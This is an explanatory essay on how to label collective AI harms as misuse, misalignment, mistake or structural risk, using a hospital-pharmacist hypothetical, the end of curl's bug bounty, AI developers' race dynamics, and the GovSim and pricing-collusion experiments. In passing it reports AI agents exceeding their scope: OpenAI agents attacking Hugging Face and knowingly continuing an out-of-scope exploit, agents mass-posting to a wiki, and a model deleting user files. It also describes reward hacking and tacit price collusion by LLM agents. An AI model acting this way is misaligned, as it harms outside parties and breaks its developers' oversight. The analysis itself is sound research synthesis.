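# Misuse, misalignment or accident? Classifying collective AI harms that arise from individually acceptable decisions

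## What misuse, misalignment and accident mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety usually sort harmful events by cause. They call an event misuse when a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, an accident when a system behaves in a way that nobody wanted, and misalignment when a system acts against its developer's intentions. These terms suit events with one immediate cause, such as a fraud or a crash. Other harms build up over years from decisions by many people, firms or governments, each of whom could justify their choice by ordinary standards, given what the others were doing. Researchers disagree about what to call these harms, and the name affects how people respond to them.

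Suppose one hundred hospitals each have to decide whether an AI system should check prescriptions in place of pharmacists. The system works as specified and costs less than the staff. A hospital that switches can spend the savings on patients, and it can reasonably expect to hire pharmacists from elsewhere if the system ever goes down. As the hospitals switch one by one, pharmacists retire or move to other work, and few students train for a job that has almost disappeared. After some years, almost nobody in the region could take over the checking during a failure. Nobody meant any harm, but every hospital had relied on a shared pool of trained people that none of them was maintaining.

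### What each word requires

Harm counts as misuse only if someone used the AI wrongly. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse as people using AI "in an unethical manner", with malicious motives as the clearest case. They gave faked videos for political disruption as an example. The system itself may work perfectly, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes this in its definition of misuse, which concerns harmful human purposes "that a system may follow accurately".

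An accident requires a malfunction, in the broad sense of any behaviour the designers didn't want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's typical example is a self-driving car that collides with something because it misreads its surroundings.

Misalignment, in the narrow sense, requires a system to act against its developer's intent. For example, Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that METR, an organisation that tests such models, called the episode a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. Großmann also describes a looser usage, in which any harmful outcome counts as misalignment, including harmful collective effects.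 He warns that the word then becomes an untestable catch-all explanation for failure.

### From accidents to four risk areas

The accident label comes from technical research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people put a badly designed AI system to real use. A longer definition in the same paper describes a designer who had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and whose system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Both definitions identify an accident by comparing the result with the designer's purpose.

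"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The designer may specify the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision because it is rewarded for finding no mess (reward hacking). The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot has to tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones (the problem of scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the learning may go wrong, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet while exploring, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

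All five of these problems occur within a single system, where an engineer can look for them. But Amodei and colleagues also wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms that a decision causes to people other than the one who decides. The disappearance of pharmacists is such a harm, but it arises from hospitals' staffing decisions, and a better objective for the checking software would not prevent it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what such technical frameworks fail to address.

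The pairing of accidents with misuse is slightly older. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used both headings in 2016 to explain the funding priorities of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He added a third group, "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality and employment. He tentatively gave this group lower priority because he expected such risks to develop gradually and leave time to respond, to do less extreme damage, and to be less neglected. The argument about time is weaker for the hospitals. Their loss is also gradual, but a hospital that notices it can do little alone, because it would have to pay for pharmacists whom the others could then hire away.

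In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the split between misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field". They thought it hid too much, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent at that step, either a malicious user whose motives or access ought to change or an engineer who ought to have been more careful.

Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, set out four areas of risk in April 2025. In Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the definitions run as follows:

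- Misuse: the user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", and does so "against the intent of the developer".
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistake: the AI system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", but did not know that these "would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend".

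The remaining area, structural risk, covers harm from the interactions of many parties that a change in one party's conduct would not have prevented.

The border between misalignment and mistake depends on what it means for a system to know something, and Shah and colleagues define this very broadly. They call the reason for a harmful output intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, because it is present in the system or in its training. Behaviour with an intrinsic reason counts as misaligned, even when the system could not put the reason into words. On this view, a lending model that turns down minority applicants because some part of it responds to their status is misaligned, though it has no plan and hides nothing. A reason is extrinsic when it lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, and the harmful output is then a mistake. Their example is a normally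 funny joke about death that reaches a user who happens to be at a funeral.

As a result, some behaviour is now classified differently. In 2016, a robot that covered up a mess to collect its reward was a textbook example of an accident. The DeepMind scheme classifies this behaviour as misalignment if it does harm, because the paper lists flawed specifications as one of two sources of misalignment. Only part of the old accident category remains, now called a mistake. Everyday use also mixes the terms. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes a machine-written explanation that attributes the data loss to "malfunction and misalignment".

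Shah and colleagues accept this kind of overlap. They say that their list is "not a categorization" and that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. That would be both misuse and misalignment, and the defences against both would apply.

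### What follows from the label

The DeepMind areas can overlap because their purpose is practical. Shah and colleagues group pathways to harm that similar countermeasures could block. They ask which actor, if any, has bad intent, because stopping a hostile person takes different tools from stopping a hostile system. Each label therefore implies particular remedies and an expectation about who should act.

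| Area | Driver of the risk | Main remedies | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hostile user | Limits on access, training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, protection of model weights | Mainly the developer |
| Misalignment | A hostile AI system | Better oversight in training; monitoring and access control in case training fails | Mainly the developer |
| Mistake | A complex world | More capable systems, safety checks before an action takes effect, release in stages, no use where stakes are extreme | Developers and the organisations that use their systems |
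| Structural risk | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions | Bodies with influence over many parties at once |

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment as sources of severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, and an AI developer is poorly placed to create new norms or institutions. This exclusion reflects a division of labour, not the importance of structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category". They also note that better alignment techniques would help regulators hold models to loosely worded rules. If the developer of the checking software classified the loss of the pharmacists as a structural risk, it would find no task in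 this plan, but if it classified the loss as misalignment, its engineers would retrain software that already does its job.

The label also affects whose advice people seek. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse consult experts in other fields with dangerous applications, such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents consult machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to be consulted too, since many of them study how bad outcomes that nobody wanted come about.

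A remedy for one category of harm can make another worse, so a wrong diagnosis can do damage as well as waste effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully carries out its user's goals is more useful to a user with terrible goals. Their argument concerns future systems of general intelligence, and they hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

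Labels also affect what the public hears about. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The company then promised a framework for reporting misaligned model behaviour. Such a framework should cover agents that fill an outside website with posts, but it would not give hospitals or software companies a reason to report that a region was running out of pharmacists.

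### The kind of event and the duty to answer for it

Misuse, misalignment and mistake describe what kind of event has happened. Who must explain, repair or pay for it is a separate question, and published classifications sometimes confuse the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk according to "who or what bears primary responsibility". This causes little confusion in a plain case of misuse, because the person who meant the harm is also the obvious person to blame. For misalignment, the scheme assigns responsibility to the AI system, which cannot pay compensation, and overlooks the people who trained, sold or installed it. For systemic risk, it assigns responsibility to a set of "emergent effects", which cannot be held to account. The scheme is concerned with causal responsibility, as a guide to where one might intervene, and may work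 well enough for that purpose, but assigning blame or liability needs further argument.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on tracing AI agents back to the people who run them, more cleanly separates the type of harm from the question of whose agent caused it. It sorts harm by whether the operator was benign or malicious, but treats identifying the deployment as a step before any response. When an outside attacker causes an agent to do harm, the attacker is the proximate cause and the operator's account remains responsible for the session. That difference affects what should happen after the tracing, but the agent has to be traced in either case.

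Company filings show how far the two questions can diverge even when the event is easy to classify. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings in which companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. It checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. For 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, the company had done neither. Most of these were clear misuse, such as scam advertisements on Facebook with faked video. The scammer was to blame and the victims bore the loss. Little of it reached the company, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

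The contrast is sharper between other kinds of harm. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, where a system errs, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the latter harms fall on the public at large and so rarely give any individual a claim against the company. They could observe disclosures but not costs, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The patients of the hundred hospitals would be in much the same position. All are worse off without the pharmacists, but it is hard to say which patient could bring a claim, or against which hospital.

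## How acceptable decisions add up to a collective harm

Suppose that a hospital gains 3 units of money when it replaces its pharmacists with the AI system. Each switch also shrinks the region's pool of pharmacists, which makes help during a failure scarcer and more expensive. Suppose this costs each of the hundred hospitals 0.1 units, including the one that switched.

Switching therefore leaves a hospital 2.9 units better off than keeping its pharmacists, whatever the others do. It moves from 0 to 2.9 if no other hospital has switched, and from −9.9 to −7 if the other ninety-nine have. But when all hundred have switched, each has gained 3 and lost 10, which leaves it 7 units worse off than if none had switched.

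Each switch saves the hospital that makes it 3 units but causes 10 units of damage, of which that hospital bears only 0.1 and its neighbours bear 9.9. The loss is also slow to appear, because the first hospital to switch remains better off than before until the thirtieth switches. A hospital that regretted its choice at the end could repair little by itself, since rehiring its pharmacists would cost it 3 units and gain it back only 0.1.

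### The shared pasture and the bug bounty

The best-known account of this pattern is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. An encyclopedia entry with the same title summarises his reasoning. An extra animal does little damage compared with what its owner gains, so well-intentioned but self-interested herdsmen keep adding animals until they have destroyed the pasture.

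Hardin also explained why a commons can look safe for centuries. Wars, poaching and disease may keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can support. Overuse starts when life becomes more stable and those checks disappear.

AI has weakened this kind of check for people who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In April 2019, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws through a program known as a bug bounty. Writing a plausible report once took some effort, but AI systems can now produce one in moments. In January 2026, the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours and had logged twenty since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Someone had to check each one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in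 a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* that the stream of worthless submissions took "a serious mental toll" and that some took a long time to debunk.

Stenberg tried several remedies before he ended the bounty. As LWN reported, he added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January the project stopped paying for reports. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the payments had created "too strong incentives" for people to invent flaws and report them in bad faith.

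That phrase is a reason to be cautious about the example. Someone who invents a flaw to collect a reward has not made an acceptable decision, and Stenberg suspected many reporters of bad faith. But others used AI well, and the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites his estimate that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports had led to corrections. A reporter without much expertise may honestly not know whether an AI system has found a real flaw, and may reasonably leave the maintainers to check. The maintainers' time is then a commons that honest and dishonest reporters both use up.

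### A threshold in the pool of pharmacists

A shared resource can also collapse all at once. Suppose the region manages perfectly well until sixty hospitals have switched, when the last training course closes and the pool collapses. The total loss is 1,000 units, or 10 for each hospital in the region. The table compares this version with the one in which every switch does a little damage.

| Hospitals that have switched | Even damage: each that switched | Even damage: each that did not | Even damage: all together | Threshold: each that switched | Threshold: each that did not | Threshold: all together |
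|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | −7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | −3 | −210 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| 59 | −2.9 | −5.9 | −413 | 3 | 0 | 177 |
| 60 | −3 | −6 | −420 | −7 | −10 | −820 |
| 100 | −7 | none left | −700 | −7 | none left | −700 |

With a threshold, the first fifty-nine switches harm nobody and save 177 units. The sixtieth saves 3 and destroys 1,000. If a hospital knew it would be sixtieth, even a selfish one would refuse to switch, because it would gain 3 and lose 10. After the collapse, the remaining forty have nothing left to protect, so each gains 3 by switching. The region's final outcome is the same as when every switch does equal damage.

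Hospitals would stop at fifty-nine if they were fully informed, but they are unlikely to know where the threshold lies or how many others are about to switch. A hospital that puts the chance of being the sixtieth at *p* expects to gain 3 − 10*p* by switching, which is positive if *p* is below 30%. The expected result for all the hospitals together is 3 − 1,000*p*, which is negative if *p* is above 0.3%. When *p* is between 0.3% and 30%, switching is in the hospital's interest, but the region has good reason to stop it.

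A hospital with no information might treat all hundred places in the order as equally likely, so that *p* is 1%. It then expects to gain 2.9, while the expected effect on the whole region is minus 7. A hospital therefore faces the same expected gain and regional effect when deciding as it does with even damage.

If every switch does the same damage, each hospital can afterwards trace 9.9 units of other people's losses to its own switch. But if all hundred hospitals have switched and together crossed a threshold, no single hospital was pivotal, because the pool would have collapsed even if that hospital had not switched. The arithmetic does not settle whether a hospital can still have acted wrongly, which is a question for moral philosophy.

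### Competition that displaces whoever abstains

In the version with even damage, a hospital that keeps its pharmacists gives up 2.9 units and spares its neighbours 9.9. Competition can make this restraint useless. If insurers moved their patients to cheaper hospitals until a hospital that still paid pharmacists had to close, and a rival with the AI system took over its beds, the region would lose those pharmacists anyway.

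The companies that build the most capable AI models describe their position in similar terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development in February 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to accelerate as hard as they can, even if humanity would be better off with a slower arrival (*OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, The Indian Express).

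Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the standard game theory term for this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would do better if all held back. The hospitals with even damage are in a prisoner's dilemma with a hundred players.

The signatories agreed more about the pressure than about a remedy. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The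 Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reproduced OpenAI's reply, which placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future".

Anthropic's chief executive had moved further by September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
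- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators, which a company can do without falling far behind. Limits on speed would have to wait until other companies agreed to them.

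Despite this pressure, a company can slow some of its work by itself, at least for a while. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and reported that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards its proposed rules. But the signatories doubted that any one company could slow down by itself on the scale they thought the world might need.

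A company that tries to stay ahead for the sake of safety can also add to the pressure on its rivals. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry, because competitors copy the practices that attract good staff. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better standards, and thinks the better standards don't justify the faster development because even Anthropic's are far too low. Several companies may each sincerely believe that they would be a more careful leader than their competitors, and if they act on that belief, all of them go faster.

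Competition may also push a company into indefensible conduct. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Boeing hid limitations of its 737 Max airliner while trying to catch up with Airbus. This concealment falls outside the pattern because it was not acceptable, but the incentive behind it was the same.

An agreement among the developers would be the obvious solution, but US competition law makes one risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds more broadly that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even where the benefit is clear. An article in Lawfare explains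 that a pause each company decides on independently raises little concern, since a case of this kind depends on there being an agreement. A company that pauses alone therefore takes the least legal risk but is the most exposed to its competitors.

### Drift by small steps

In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described another way in which sensible choices can lead to an unwanted result. He imagined a hundred consumers who each choose a small option, *x*, and whose choices together bring about a large market decision, *X*. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his conclusion that those consumers would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked. Kahn thought that consumers could be harmed by their own free choices because they made each one in such a narrow context.

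The hospitals fit this description closely. If they had voted once on whether all or none of them should switch, they would have unanimously chosen none, because switching together would have left each hospital 7 units worse off. But nobody holds that vote, and each hospital takes earlier switches as given. The fortieth hospital compares a region where thirty-nine have switched with one where forty have, and finds that switching makes it 2.9 units better off. No hospital compares its position with the one it had before the first switch.

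Passenger railways are a real example. Travellers chose between trains, cars and planes one journey at a time, while much more money went into roads and aviation than into rail. According to the website Living Economics' account of Kahn's argument, people might have chosen trains often enough to produce a different mix of transport if trains had received comparable investment. Travellers could not choose that investment when they bought a ticket. The site adds that only a government can put such a large decision to voters, and that governments often fail to do so because of special interests or lack of foresight.

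Drift can also happen inside one organisation, with no conflict between its members. A hospital might have pharmacists review all of an AI system's results in the first year, only those for dangerous drugs in the second, and a small sample in the third. If the hospital compares each year's errors only with the previous year's, each reduction in review may look safe.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, built a model of this process from studies of industrial accidents. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, intolerable workload and unsafe work. Managers push away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overload by looking for ways to save effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and these two pressures favour the variations that lead towards the limit of safety. Safety campaigns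 push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

Rasmussen's example was a ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The ferry was less stable because the shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and there were too many passengers. The company had also moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, docking procedures had changed, and managers were pressing crews for time. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money within their own area. Rasmussen argued that they could hardly have seen how all the decisions fit together during their daily work. He thought that if someone had prevented the particular mistake that set off the disaster, another would very likely have set it off later.

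Backup systems can hide this movement. When a process has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so people learn that they can do without it. According to Rasmussen, how far one person can safely go then depends on which defences others have already breached. For example, a hospital that plans to borrow pharmacists during a failure is acting safely as long as its neighbours still employ some. Their staffing decisions can make its plan worthless even if it changes nothing itself.

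The evidence for the model comes mainly from investigations of disasters. Organisations that faced the same pressures but stopped in time produced no court reports, so we cannot tell from these cases how common drift is. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the movement towards the boundary in a variety of scenarios. This supports the logic of the model but does not show how often real organisations behave this way. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis applies a similar idea to whole societies, in which people would lose influence step by step as AI replaced their participation.

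### Who bears the loss, and what the excuse depends on

In the figures so far, the hospitals themselves bear the damage, so they all regret the result and share an interest in preventing it. If the 10 units of damage from each switch fell on patients instead, then after all hundred hospitals had switched, the hospitals would be 300 units better off in total and the patients 1,000 units worse off. The hospitals would have no reason to regret the result or negotiate with one another. Patients would have to obtain a change through politics, the courts or their choice of hospital.

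Curl's reporters resemble the hospitals in this second case, since the maintainers did the wasted work and the reporters lost little more than the chance of a reward. The developers' race is closer to the first, because many of the signatories count themselves among the people at risk. But outsiders may also have reason to fear a bargain among the deciders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that paced development would protect large companies such as Anthropic from newcomers that could not afford to comply with regulation. Even someone who wants a slowdown should take this objection seriously, because competition law exists to stop companies from benefiting one another at the public's expense.

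The excuses also differ in whether they depend on what others do. A person who finds a genuine flaw in curl can justify reporting it whatever anyone else does. The eightieth hospital in the threshold version has a conditional excuse. It can say that the pool has already collapsed, so its own pharmacists would no longer protect anyone. A developer that presses ahead because its competitors would otherwise overtake it has a conditional excuse too. Its competitors give the same excuse, which none of them could use if they all stopped.

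This affects which remedy would work. A developer that wants to slow down if others do needs only reliable evidence that they are slowing down. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would also need to face a penalty for racing ahead, because it would gain by doing so even if it knew its competitors had slowed, just as a hospital gains 2.9 units even when all the others keep their pharmacists. A company's public statements cannot show which kind of company it is. According to Holland & Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it, but they gave up little by supporting it publicly.

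### Commons that people have kept

English villages grazed common land for hundreds of years without the ruin that Hardin expected from a logic that "remorselessly generates tragedy". Many communities still share such resources without exhausting them. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected cases in her book *Governing the Commons*. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* summarises her work as showing that local communities with regulated access to a resource have managed it prudently, some without rules from above.

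Hardin's pasture was unregulated and open to everyone. To regulate access, people have to know who the users are, see roughly how much each one takes, and be able to do something about those who take too much. The four patterns differ in how easily people can meet these conditions.

The hospitals that share the damage evenly are well placed to agree to keep their pharmacists. There are a hundred of them, and none could easily hide that it had dismissed its pharmacists. Not all of them would have to join. If thirty-one hospitals kept their pharmacists, each would give up 3 units and avoid 3.1 units of damage, even if the other sixty-nine switched. Any member could still gain 2.9 units by leaving while the rest stayed, so the group would need a penalty larger than that. Curl could not regulate access in this way, because anyone could open an account and nobody could verify how a report was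 produced. Its maintainers instead removed the reward, which reduced the gain from a bad report without requiring them to identify the sender.

When harm begins at a threshold, the remedy is to limit how many hospitals switch. If the hospitals allowed fifty-nine to switch and shared the 177 units of savings equally among all of them, each would be 1.77 units better off. If they were unsure where the threshold lay, they could stop at fifty. They would give up 27 units of savings, which is small compared with a loss of 1,000. It would be harder to choose which hospitals may switch and to make them share the savings.

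Frontier developers are few and know one another, but much of their work is secret, and an American agreement would not bind some of their foreign competitors. In Amodei's plan, outside evaluators are meant to show what each company does. He does not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation would impose rules from above, which some of the communities Ostrom studied managed without.

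With drift, people may not notice that they are using anything up, so they see no reason to make rules about it. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. He thought a wider safety margin would probably not last, because people under pressure adapt to it and use up the extra room. The hospitals could make their boundary visible by turning off the checking software at many sites on the same day each year and counting the pharmacists available to take over. They would need to compare that number with the one from before the first hospital switched, since a comparison with the previous year would show only another small decline.

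## Experiments in which AI systems do their jobs and the group does badly

The hospital example uses invented figures and assumes that each hospital follows its own interest. Researchers have tested similar situations with real AI systems by giving each one an ordinary task and recording the effects on the group or the public. In some of these experiments, every system did as it was told and other people were still worse off. In others, the systems misjudged their situation or broke their instructions, so a different label fits.

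### A fishery run by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation on which much later work builds. Five copies of one language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. A run lasts up to twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

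The agents can safely take 50 tons a month between them, which gives each of them 120 tons over the year. But an agent can gain by taking more than its share. If it catches 20 tons in the first month while the others catch 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. To restore the full stock, the group must then limit itself to 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each. That agent has gained 10 tons and given up 4, while each of the others has lost 4, so most of the damage falls on the others, as it did with the hospitals.

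Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to explain the rules without encouraging either greed or cooperation. They ran each model five times in each version. The table gives the results for some of the models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average yield per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
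| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The weakest models used up the shared stock in the first month, which left each agent with a sixth of what it could have had. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. When they asked the models to choose a harvest outside the group, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the shared stock last longer.

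Warning the agents, in one added sentence, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a test of universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out for themselves, so the improvement may owe as much to help with arithmetic as to moral reasoning.

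The weakest models' failures are best classified as mistakes in Google DeepMind's sense, because the agents tried to do their task and caused a collapse that they apparently could not predict. The stronger models kept the stock going for longer but were still vulnerable to a single member with different instructions. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined a group of GPT-4o agents, only five of fifteen runs lasted the full year, and the average yield fell from 66 to 34.8.

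### Public goods and newer models

Better reasoning does not reliably make language models cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public-goods games, in which each player receives some money and can pay part of it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. Each player does best by paying nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with several players. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than ordinary ones. According to a summary of this work in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the reasoning models also avoided the cost of punishing free-riders more often, and both individual and group earnings were lower.

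*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) is closer to the hospital case because each agent has a reasonable job. Four agents manage electricity for users who have a surplus by day and need power at night, and they draw on a shared reserve that recovers if they use it moderately. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own electricity service running, with no mention of preserving the reserve. The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, all much newer than the models in the original GovSim. The agents took so much that they undermined their own aim, an outcome the paper's subtitle calls "self-defeating over-appropriation".

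The paper treats this as a possible "system-level alignment failure", which uses misalignment in its broad sense. Because the trouble comes from how the agents interact, it could also be classed as structural risk, depending on who controls them. If four households had each bought an agent from a different company, no household could protect the reserve by changing its own agent's instructions. In the experiment, one team wrote the instructions for all four agents and could have told each of them to protect the reserve. An electricity company that ran all the agents could do the same, and if it called the loss structural, it would overlook a fix it could make alone.

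These failures don't show that AI agents are generally worse at sharing than people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven language models with patterns from experiments on people. In public-goods games, people usually contribute less as they notice others doing the same. A simple model of this behaviour contributed 48% of its money at the start and 7% at the end. Only one of the eleven language models reduced its contributions, and seven were contributing more at the end than at the start.

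In the same study, players could pay to punish one another, which is supposed to support cooperation, but the models that spent most on punishment were those whose contributions fell furthest. In the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time, but every language model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. A simulated society made up of copies of one model could therefore be harmonious or completely selfish, depending on the model chosen.

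The language of the instructions matters too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) ran a ten-round public-goods game with models from the Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT families. Cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and often fell faster with Vietnamese instructions than with English ones. The incentives were the same in both languages, so a collapse in cooperation in one such game is weak evidence of how the same agents would behave in another setting.

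### High prices without an agreement

The agents in the fishery would all have gained by holding back, but when competing sellers hold back from cutting prices, they gain at their customers' expense. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, explain that these programs kept prices high by responding to a price cut with several periods of lower prices. The practical danger seemed limited because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

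Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues put them in the same kind of market. Two firms each had a separate agent based on GPT-4 set their prices for 300 periods. The agent's instructions gave it one top priority, to "maximize the user's profit in the long run", and did not suggest collusion or warn against price wars. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a machine.

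The experiment's demand formula shows what the firms stood to gain. With the currency scaled so that a unit costs 1 to make, a firm that charges *p*₁ against a rival charging *p*₂ sells 100*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1) units, where *x* = e^(4(2 − *p*)) for each firm. This gives the following benchmarks:

| Situation in one period | Price | Profit per firm | Units sold by both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm does the best it can against the other's price | 1.47 | 22 | 94 |
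| One owner sets both prices | 1.92 | 34 | 73 |

High prices are hard to sustain because a firm whose rival charges 1.92 could undercut it by charging 1.66 and earn about 41 in that period. The firm has a reason not to do this only if it expects the rival to respond in later periods.

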